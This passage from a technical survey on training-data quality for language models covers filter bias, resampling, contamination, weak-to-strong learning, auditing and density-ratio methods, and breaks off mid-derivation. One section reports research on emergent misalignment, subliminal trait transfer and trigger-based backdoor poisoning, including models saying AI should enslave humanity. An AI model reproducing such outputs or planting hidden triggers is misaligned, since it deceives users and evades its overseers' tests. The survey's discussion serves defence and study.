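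They also report that filtered data can beat the trusted set itself, even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. They first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the bulk and treated this as a new, very large trusted set. They then trained a second classifier on that set and selected the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. This is good evidence that more trusted data isn't always better. However, the "trusted" data here were themselves filtered web pages, so the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one. It doesn't show that filtered web text beats an equally large collection that experts have checked.

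Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the score measures general quality. They divided the bulk into bands by OpenOrca score and trained a model on each. Models trained on middle-scoring bands predicted the top 5% of documents better than a model trained on that 5% did, possibly because the middle bands are more varied.

The score can also reflect incidental features of the trusted set. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short documents higher scores. Changing the lengths in the trusted sample didn't fix this. The bias disappeared only when the researchers chose bulk training examples of similar length. Before training a large model, a developer can check for this kind of problem by comparing the length and formatting of the selected documents with those of the trusted set.

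### Resampling instead of thresholding

The idea of resampling web text to match a target predates this analysis. GPT-3's developers had already added random noise to the cutoff so that some low-scoring documents would be kept. They kept a document if its score exceeded 1 − β, with β drawn from a Pareto distribution. If that distribution starts at zero and has the usual shape parameter of 9, a document that scores 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, and one that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance. This adds variety but doesn't guarantee that the result has the same proportions as the trusted set.

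*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method with a clearer target, called DSIR. It counts the single words and adjacent word pairs in each document and assigns them to 10,000 buckets. It then estimates how often each bucket occurs in the trusted set and in the bulk, uses those frequencies to calculate a density ratio for each document, and samples documents in proportion to the ratio. Two documents with the same counts get the same weight, even if one is nonsense. DSIR selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

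The researchers gave RoBERTa, an earlier language model, extra training on selected data and tested it on eight classification tasks. The average scores were close:

| Selection method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.20 |
| Random selection | 82.58 |
| Classifier with noisy threshold | 82.88 |
| Manual curation | 83.46 |
| Classifier, top-scoring documents only | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

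DSIR beat simply keeping the top-scoring documents by 0.11 points, which is too little to establish that resampling is better. Across methods, data with word frequencies closer to the target's tended to produce better scores, with a correlation of 0.82. But the target in the RoBERTa experiments was a sample of unlabelled text from the test task itself, so a closer match to the target was also a closer match to the test. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Nait Saada and colleagues, who found that test scores rose as the match got worse.

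Nait Saada and colleagues similarly compared filtering with CRISP, a newer resampling method that groups the bulk into clusters and draws from them to match the trusted set. CRISP gave a lower loss on the trusted set than filtering did. It also gave better test accuracy when ARC-Easy was the trusted set, but worse accuracy when OpenOrca was. Resampling is therefore the better choice when the developer believes the trusted set has the right proportions, while filtering is better when the set is only a rough guide to what to remove.

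Both methods depend on choosing the right trusted set. When Xie and colleagues selected data for one task and tested on another, the worst choice of target for each task reduced the score by 6% on average, and by 30% for detecting partisan news.

### Whose writing counts as trusted

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. Their trusted set contained equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools, which let them compare similar writing by students from different places.

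Schools in urban, wealthy and educated areas got higher average scores, as did larger schools. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

- a population 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in a fully rural county where 20% do. If the first also has four times as many students and home values in its area are four times as high, the regression predicts a gap of about 12 points. These and a few other school characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict poorly for any single newspaper. But a filter that processes billions of documents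 can still shift the overall mix of documents.

The same filter was a poor guide to other kinds of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below fan fiction. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to include personal experiences.

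These results don't separate the effect of the trusted set from the effect of the classifier. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the trusted set by changing only that set, using pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. In a simulation that kept the top-scoring 10% of pages, a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of pages from news and media sites. One trained on Wikipedia favoured research and university sites most, keeping 26% of their pages. Removing the bottom 10% according to the GPT-3-style filter eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages. Across the classifiers, people in less prestigious occupations had slightly lower scores.

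Filters can also favor one dialect over another. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 were more likely to remove it than to remove White Mainstream English from the same web collection. African American Language appeared in about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, and in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, the portion of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The exact shares are uncertain because they come from an automatic detector, and native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the detected texts they checked.

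Keeping more of this text wouldn't necessarily represent the dialect's speakers better. In another web dataset, the annotators judged that 51% of the texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts. A developer who wants a model to understand the dialect would need to find good examples for the trusted set, preferably with help from people who speak it.

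Some of these differences come from style rather than content. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from a language model's ratings of educational value instead of from a trusted set, but style also affects its scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite web pages in an encyclopaedic style while preserving the information. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

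### Filters for other languages

Many languages lack a good trusted set. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) instead trains a filter with structured, knowledge-rich examples as the positives, including questions from multilingual benchmarks, and random web documents as the negatives. The language model never trains on the benchmark questions, but the filter selects documents that resemble them. Higher scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the data are better in general.

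A filter can also work in a language absent from its training data. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French. A model trained on the filtered text averaged 41.5% on French tests, compared with 40.9% when the filter was trained on French and 39.5% with no filter. French results can change by 0.8 points depending on the random sample used to train the classifier, which is more than the gap between the two filters, so they are best treated as performing about equally well. The researchers can't tell whether the classifier recognises good writing or only formatting that its trusted examples share across languages.

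They also found that how strict the filter should be varies by language. Keeping 15% of documents instead of 10% raised the French average from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Arabic, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% or 20%, but the stricter settings left so little text that the researchers had to repeat it five or ten times, which may account for the difference.

The newest work, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026), extends English filters to more than 100 languages. The team translated about 5 million web documents into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. Models with up to 8 billion parameters did about as well when trained on the data it selected as when trained on data from the best existing multilingual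 filter.

On a test of cultural knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with the adapted filter and 61.4% with the existing one. With a version of the adapted filter trained only on English text, the score was 59.3%. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting a filter through translation doesn't add cultural bias, though they note that this assumes the English classifier is unbiased. The comparison also can't detect any bias that both filters share.

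The averages also hide differences between countries. The adapted filter scored higher than the existing one on questions about China (57.6% against 54.2%) but lower on Japan (71.7% against 79.3%) and France (57.1% against 64.3%). These are small samples. The French scores equal 8/14 and 9/14, so the difference could be a single question.

### Checking each slice

A developer can detect unwanted filtering by holding out part of the trusted set before training the classifier and dividing the held-out examples into slices. Slicing by classifier score shows whether the filter is discarding part of the trusted set, and slicing by topic, source, dialect or length helps show which part. The developer then trains two small models, one on a random sample of the bulk data and one on the same amount of filtered data, and compares their loss on each slice.

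In the example above, suppose the loss counts only a document's type, and the model trained on filtered data gives a 1% probability to forum posts, which it never saw. The losses, in nats, are then:

| Slice of the trusted set | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations (50%) | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| News reports (30%) | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Forum posts (20%) | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| Average | 1.61 | 1.71 |

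The average rises by only 0.1, which is easy to dismiss, while the loss on forum posts is nine times as high. The developer can first run a check that takes less compute and needs no language model, by scoring the held-out trusted documents and counting how many in each slice would pass the threshold. In this example, no forum posts would pass.

A rising loss doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, so someone should read a sample of the affected slice. If the slice is junk, the developer can leave the filter alone and remove the junk from the trusted set too. If the slice is worth keeping, the developer can loosen the threshold, resample by r, or set a quota for each slice and filter within it.

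In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats to test quotas. With models of 1 billion parameters, selecting data with FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%, and adding quotas raised it to 56.2%. Copying the mix of topics and formats that the classifier selects, without using its scores for individual documents, preserved up to 84% of its benefit, so much of what looked like selection for quality was a change of topic and format. Wettig and colleagues chose their quotas to improve two of the tests, whereas a developer who wants to match the trusted set would use that set's proportions.

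None of these checks can detect a group that the trusted set leaves out, because the set has no slice for that group on which the loss could rise. To find such a group, the developer needs writing of known origin from outside the trusted set, like the school newspapers Gururangan and colleagues had. Running the filter on that writing shows how many documents from each group it would discard.

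## How errors in the reference data reach the model

No selection method removes every wrong answer from a reference set. To study what the remaining errors do, researchers often treat the reference distribution as a mixture of a good source and a bad one:

ρ(y|x) = (1 − ε)·ρ*(y|x) + ε·ν(y|x)

Here ν is the distribution of faulty answers, and ε, the contamination, is the share of the reference set that comes from ν. The total variation distance from ρ to ρ* equals ε times the distance from ν to ρ*, so it can't exceed ε.

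This model suits wrong answers better than missing ones. In the running example, only a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, but ε = 0.1 doesn't fit, because terse answers from the intended source would then make up 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the data, and ρ has only 20%. The smallest ε that fits is 0.5, with a "faulty" source that gives full correct answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. If the writers had kept the intended balance of full and terse answers among their correct ones, ρ would be 54% full, 36% terse and 10% wrong, and ε would be 0.1.

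When 10% of the reference examples are faulty, the trained model's error rate can be near zero or far above 10%, and its errors can appear on prompts unrelated to those examples.

### Errors that the model copies

A model that perfectly matches the reference distribution ρ gives a faulty answer with probability ε, the share of faulty answers in ρ. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) shows this for simulated robots that learn from a mixture of expert and non-expert behaviour. Exact matching reproduces the mixture, which equals the expert's behaviour only if all the demonstrations come from experts.

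The share of faulty examples varies from one situation to another, so the overall share, ε, can be misleading. Suppose 2% of a reference set is faulty, and tax questions make up 1% of the sound examples but 30% of the faulty ones. Then 38% of the tax answers are faulty, and a model that matches them gives bad tax advice at the same rate.

One remedy is to stop requiring an exact match with the reference data. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studies robots that learn from a few expert demonstrations and a large collection of unknown quality. Earlier methods penalised the robot for any departure from the large collection, so even perfect behaviour incurred a penalty. Yu and colleagues penalise the robot only where the density ratio between its behaviour and the collection exceeds a cap.

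The contamination model can be used to choose the cap. Since ρ is at least (1 − ε)ρ* everywhere, the ratio ρ*/ρ is at most 1/(1 − ε), or 1.11 when ε is 0.1. With a cap of 1.11, a model can drop every wrong answer without penalty. It can also keep them all without penalty, so something else has to favour the good answers. In the robot experiments, the expert demonstrations did this. The method beat the best earlier one by more than 30% on average across 22 settings.

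### Errors that average out

Developers often run a model at a low temperature, a setting that makes it favour its likeliest answers. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. If there are only two possible answers and the wrong one has probability e, the new error rate is

e² / (e² + (1 − e)²)

| Error rate in the data | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.25 |
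|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% |

Sharpening a model's output by lowering the sampling temperature makes mistakes that most demonstrators avoid rarer and mistakes that most of them share more common. This holds exactly only for one-token answers, because in longer answers temperature acts on each token separately. Rewarding a model for high scores, by contrast, can make even a rare error more common if the error scores well.

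With more than two answers, the result depends on whether the right answer is more common than each wrong one. Suppose 60% of the demonstrators are wrong, spread evenly over ten answers. The right answer has 40% and each wrong one 6%, so squaring the probabilities cuts the error rate from 60% to 18%. But if 60% are right and phrase the answer in five equally common ways, while the other 40% give an identical wrong answer, squaring raises the error rate from 40% to 69%.

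Sharpening also removes legitimate variety. Squaring and renormalizing the running example's reference distribution, 0.7/0.2/0.1, gives about 0.91/0.07/0.02. Wrong answers fall from 10% to 2%, but terse answers fall from 20% to 7%, and the distance from the intended distribution rises from 0.2 to 0.33. That trade suits a developer who cares only about correctness, but not one who is simulating a survey.

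Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model which exactly imitates a group of experts can't outscore the best of them, because its average reward is the average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which can outperform all of them. They then trained three models with 50 million parameters on chess games by online players, with the players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, while the model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players.

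The gain came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this from a majority vote if weak players mostly move sensibly and blunder in different positions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players make less varied choices. The lower entropy of players' moves in the 1500 dataset supports this, though they could measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. Another possible explanation is that 1500 is close to the limit for a model of this size that isn't given the board position, since the first two models stopped at about the same level despite training on different players.

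*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the idea with invented facts, which the model couldn't already know. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, GPT-2, a small older model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The design favours this result because the false beliefs were chosen at random, so the experts seldom shared the same wrong answer.

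Real people often share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still beat its sources if people write more about what they know. For two experts, this requires that, on average over prompts, the better expert on a prompt is also more likely to have answered it. A developer can arrange this by, for example, sending tax questions to accountants. Suppose 60% of the answers to a question repeat a common myth and the rest give the correct answer. Squaring the two shares and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the myth's share to 69%. If specialists write enough of the answers to reduce the myth's share to 30%, squaring lowers it further, to 16%.

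### Models that outperform their teachers

A model can also resist errors because of what it learned before training on the reference set. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models label data and then fine-tuned much larger models on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

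If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between its teacher and the student trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level teacher. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, and the share recovered rose to nearly 80%. The added term resembles sharpening. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that lowering the entropy of a student's predictions can help it beat its teacher.

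The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right, though larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Longer training made the copying worse. Stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but the researchers could identify that moment only by looking at the correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of a small network with plentiful data, where the student corrects wrong labels early in training and can get worse later.

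These results may not carry over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained on human text may predict human mistakes very well, which would make them easier to copy. Their method also worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to ordinary post-training.

The student gains more when its errors differ more from the teacher's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answers beyond what their accuracies would predict. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, mixing biased older data with biased weak labels will not generally recover the right answers,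 however large the sample.

Filtering the teacher's labels works better than using them all. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then fine-tuned larger students on only the labels that the network scored highest. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests for OLMo2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter student whose teacher scored 43.1%.

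| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Teacher's labels, chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Training the trust function requires correct labels, although they can come from a different test. The function also depends on the format of the task, and works less well when it is trained on multiple-choice questions and then used to assess chess moves. On hard mathematics, filtering explains only part of the improvement. A 4-billion-parameter student model's score rose from 10.9% to 22.0% with filtered labels and to 19.6% with randomly chosen ones.

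### Why robust methods assume an expert majority

When nobody knows which demonstrations are bad, an algorithm can look for two patterns of behaviour in the data, but it still needs a way to tell which one is right. If 60% of the demonstrations follow pattern A and 40% follow pattern B, the data look the same whether A is right and 40% of the demonstrations are bad, or B is right and 60% are bad. Many methods settle this by assuming that most demonstrations are good, so that ε, the fraction of bad ones, is below a half.

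The method of Tangkaratt and colleagues shows where this assumption enters. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from a comparison set, then rewards the robot for behaviour that the classifier labels as a demonstration. In ordinary imitation, the comparison set contains only the robot's own behaviour. In this method, demonstrations that look non-expert make up half the set by weight. Two classifiers, each trained on a different half of the data, select these demonstrations for each other, which makes either one less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

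If the judges have chosen the suspects correctly, half of the comparison pile is non-expert behaviour even when the robot has become a perfect expert. The method assumes that more than half of the demonstrations are expert, so expert behaviour is always more common among them than in the pile, and the judge keeps learning to favour it. If expert demonstrations were a minority, the judge could start to favour non-expert behaviour as the robot improved. The method also requires a symmetric loss, meaning that an example's losses under the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, mislabelled examples weaken the judge's training signal but don't change which judge is best.

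In four simulated tasks, this method scored best when at least 20% of the data was bad. With perfect data, ordinary adversarial imitation tended to do better. A developer who is confident that contamination is low therefore has little reason to use this robust method.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a majority by using each demonstrator's identity. If some demonstrators are more skilled than others, behaviour that is more common among certain people reveals a pattern of skill. The algorithm alternates between scoring each action and estimating each person's skill. It can still mistake the worst demonstrators for the best, so an expert checks up to five actions to find out whether it has.

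The researchers tested this with six demonstrators who behaved optimally half the time on average. On a simulated four-legged robot, their method scored 6,085, while the method that assumes most of the behaviour is optimal scored 102. When only a tenth of the behaviour was optimal, the new method still scored 5,932. These tests used a single good policy and a single bad one, whereas hired writers can be wrong in many ways. Still, the result is a good reason to record who wrote each reference answer, since doing so takes almost no effort at the time and the information is hard to recover later.

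Another approach is to repair bad demonstrations before training. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trains a denoising model on a small set of optimal demonstrations. It then adds random noise to the flawed ones, which blurs their errors, and uses the model to reconstruct clean versions. Too little noise leaves the errors in place, while too much erases the original, so the model generates a new demonstration resembling the optimal set.

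### Flaws that change behaviour elsewhere

Errors in the reference data can also affect a model's answers to unrelated prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice.

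The most informative experiment is in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), which first reported the effect. The experiment changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code didn't produce it either. So insecure code alone doesn't cause the change. Plausibly, unrequested security holes are what a malicious assistant would write, and training on them makes the model more like such an assistant in general.

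*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning weakening a model's safety training. That alone doesn't explain why the security-class version is harmless, since it also trains the model to write insecure code. A general loss of safety training is also hard to reconcile with the affected models' ability to still refuse harmful requests, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of follow-up work.

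The review also reports the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, even when researchers train only a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the model's weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes evidence about the mechanism. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, researchers isolated one direction in the model's internal activations. Adding that direction to the normal model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment. A single internal change that affects many topics would explain why training on code alters answers about philosophy.

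Most of the examples in the main experiments' data had the flaw, so the resulting rates don't predict what happens when 1% of a reference set is bad. But the survey lists cases that began with accidental contamination, so the effect doesn't require deliberately harmful data.

If the model's implicit explanation for the flaw matters, a developer can supply a harmless one. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English once the instruction was removed. The technique also reduced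 emergent misalignment.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. However, the developer has to know about a flaw to name it, and a later prompt can still bring the trait out. Inoculation is therefore useful mainly for known problems that are hard to remove.

Some traits pass to the model even though they are invisible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A model fine-tuned on numbers from a misaligned model gave misaligned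 answers nearly 10% of the time, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. Cloud and colleagues prove a related result for a teacher and student with the same starting weights. If the teacher is one small training step from those weights, then training the student one small step to imitate it, on any prompts, moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it. The numbers therefore contain no message that another reader could decode. A developer who uses a model to write reference answers should check how that model behaves in general, and preferably choose one from a different family than the model being trained.

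### When the number of bad examples matters more than their share

Deliberate attacks can work even when the poisoned data is heavily diluted, although the contamination model, which measures errors as a share of the data, suggests that adding good data reduces their effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text and inserted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

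Dilution fails here because the clean data almost never contain the trigger, so they provide almost no competing examples. In terms of the earlier tax example, overall contamination is close to zero, but contamination among documents with the trigger is 100%. Accidental errors on a rare kind of prompt persist for the same reason, so adding a million good answers about cooking doesn't correct 50 bad answers about a particular drug.

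The attack in these experiments was simple, and producing more complicated behaviour or affecting larger models may take more documents. But triggers can hide serious problems. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong.

### Correct answers that teach a model to guess

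A reference set with no errors can still make a model less truthful. Suppose expert writers correctly answer questions about the birth years of obscure poets. The model learns to answer such questions with a definite year, but it lacks the experts' knowledge. For a new poet, it matches the experts' answers best by spreading probability over the plausible years. If 50 different years seem equally likely, the model confidently states one of them and is wrong 98% of the time.

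More formally, the expert's answer depends on the prompt x and on some knowledge k that the model lacks. The closest the model can get to the expert is the average

π(y|x) = Σ P(k|x)·ρ(y|x, k)

where the sum is over everything k might be. This average has the right proportion of each year but no information about which year belongs to which poet. Sharpening doesn't help, because the likeliest year is still only slightly likelier than the others. For the same reason, a model trained to write like the authors of grant abstracts may invent findings, since it has the abstracts' style but not the research.

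In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also damages a model's existing knowledge. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varied the share that the model couldn't already answer. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned mainly the familiar facts. The test used short answers and a single model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in long replies or other models.

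The newer experiment by Becker and colleagues did use longer text. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training data made the model more accurate, but it also refused to answer much more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with no answer. Even the filtered biographies had many unsupported statements, so filtering the training data doesn't replace checking the answers.

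Asking writers to say "I don't know" when they are unsure doesn't solve the problem either. The model would learn which questions the writers find hard, which may differ from the ones it can't answer. A better method is to test the starting model first, then write answers that express uncertainty for the questions it gets wrong. The developer has to repeat this for each new starting model, because a reference set that suits a large model can teach a smaller one to guess.

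### Auditing a reference set

The simplest audit is to have someone check a random sample of examples. If the contamination is ε, the chance that all n examples in the sample are sound is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper confidence bound on contamination when the check finds no errors, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Examples checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible contamination |
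|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding one error among 300 examples raises the limit to about 1.6%. These limits apply to the whole set. If a developer checks 300 examples spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic gets 15, and nearly a fifth of the answers on any one topic could be wrong. It is better to check more examples on topics where mistakes are likely or harmful, and to report a separate limit for each.

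Random checks are impractical for finding rare, deliberate contamination. If 0.00016% of the documents in a collection were poisoned, an auditor would need to read about 1.9 million to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. Controlling who can add documents and searching for repeated unusual phrases are more promising.

The calculation also assumes that checkers recognise every error they see. If they notice only a share s of errors, the limit becomes 3/(n·s). For example, if checkers miss half the errors and find none in 300 examples, the limit on contamination is 2%. A developer can estimate s by planting known errors, but the estimate covers only the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

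Comparing two checkers' lists gives another estimate of the number of errors. Suppose the first checker finds 8 errors, the second finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The first checker found 4 of the second's 6 errors, so it probably finds about two-thirds of all errors. That suggests a total of 12, including 2 that neither checker found. This works only if the checkers miss errors independently. If they share a misconception, they overlook the same errors, their lists agree closely, and the estimate is too low.

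Using AI models as checkers can make this worse. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. An AI checker should therefore come from a different family than the model that wrote the answers, and an expert in the subject should check a sample of the answers it approves.

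Reading individual examples can't reveal traits hidden in number sequences or show which correct facts the model doesn't know. To check for both, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the starting model on part of the reference set and compare the two models' answers. The questions should include subjects that the reference set doesn't cover, and some that neither model should be able to answer. If the fine-tuned copy gives more hostile answers or confident guesses than the starting model, the data need more work, even if every example has passed inspection.

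## Estimating the gap between model and reference data

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the answers people approved. Many datasets also record answers people rejected, which show what the model should stop doing. Several newer methods use both by comparing their distributions through a density ratio. Developers can't calculate that ratio exactly because they have only samples from each distribution.

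### Why estimate the ratio directly

Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* that if we fit one model to each set of answers and divide their probabilities, small errors compound wherever the denominator is close to zero. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.01 and 0.001, the ratio is 10, but underestimating the denominator by only 0.0005 doubles the ratio to 20. Modelling each distribution is also much harder than modelling the ratio when the data are complex. A full model of text has to learn the spelling and grammar that both sets share, which cancel out in the ratio.

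A classifier avoids this work. As with the quality filters above, if a classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from sources a and b gives an example probability s of coming from a, then s/(1 − s) estimates the ratio of the example's probability under a to its probability under b.

Classification is one member of a larger family. Let R* be the true ratio a/b, let R be the estimate, and choose any function h that curves upward. The Bregman divergence measures the error at one point as the gap between h and its tangent line at the estimate:

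h(R*) − h(R) − h′(R)(R* − R)

This is zero when the estimate is right and positive otherwise. The formula contains the unknown R*, but b·R* equals a, so averaging R*·h′(R) over samples from b gives the same result as averaging h′(R) over samples from a. Apart from a constant, the average error is therefore

average over b of [h′(R)·R − h(R)] − average over a of h′(R)

which needs only samples. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, list three standard choices of h. KLIEP stands for Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, and LSIF for least-squares importance fitting.

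| Method | h(R) | Loss on b | Loss on a | Error if R* = 1, R = 2 | Error if R* = 10, R = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R) | log(1 + R) | log(1 + 1/R) | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | R | −log R | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | R² | −2R | 1 | 1 |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all three losses recover the true ratio. Otherwise, the choice of loss determines where the errors occur. Least squares gives the most weight to errors in large ratios, while the logistic loss gives little weight to even sizeable errors there.

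### Direct density ratio optimization

Higuchi and Suzuki use this framework to train a language model without a separate classifier. Their method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), needs answers that annotators have marked as preferred or rejected, but doesn't need the answers to come in pairs. Here ρ is the distribution of preferred answers and q the distribution of rejected ones. The derivation has four steps:

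1. Assume that the starting model wrote all the answers and that annotators preferred a share t of them, so π0 = tρ + (1 − t)q.
2. Divide by ρ and rearrange, which gives q/ρ = (π0/ρ − t)/(1 − t).
3. Replace the unknown ρ with the trained model, which gives the estimate g = (π0/π − t)/(1 − t). This equals q/ρ exactly when π = ρ.
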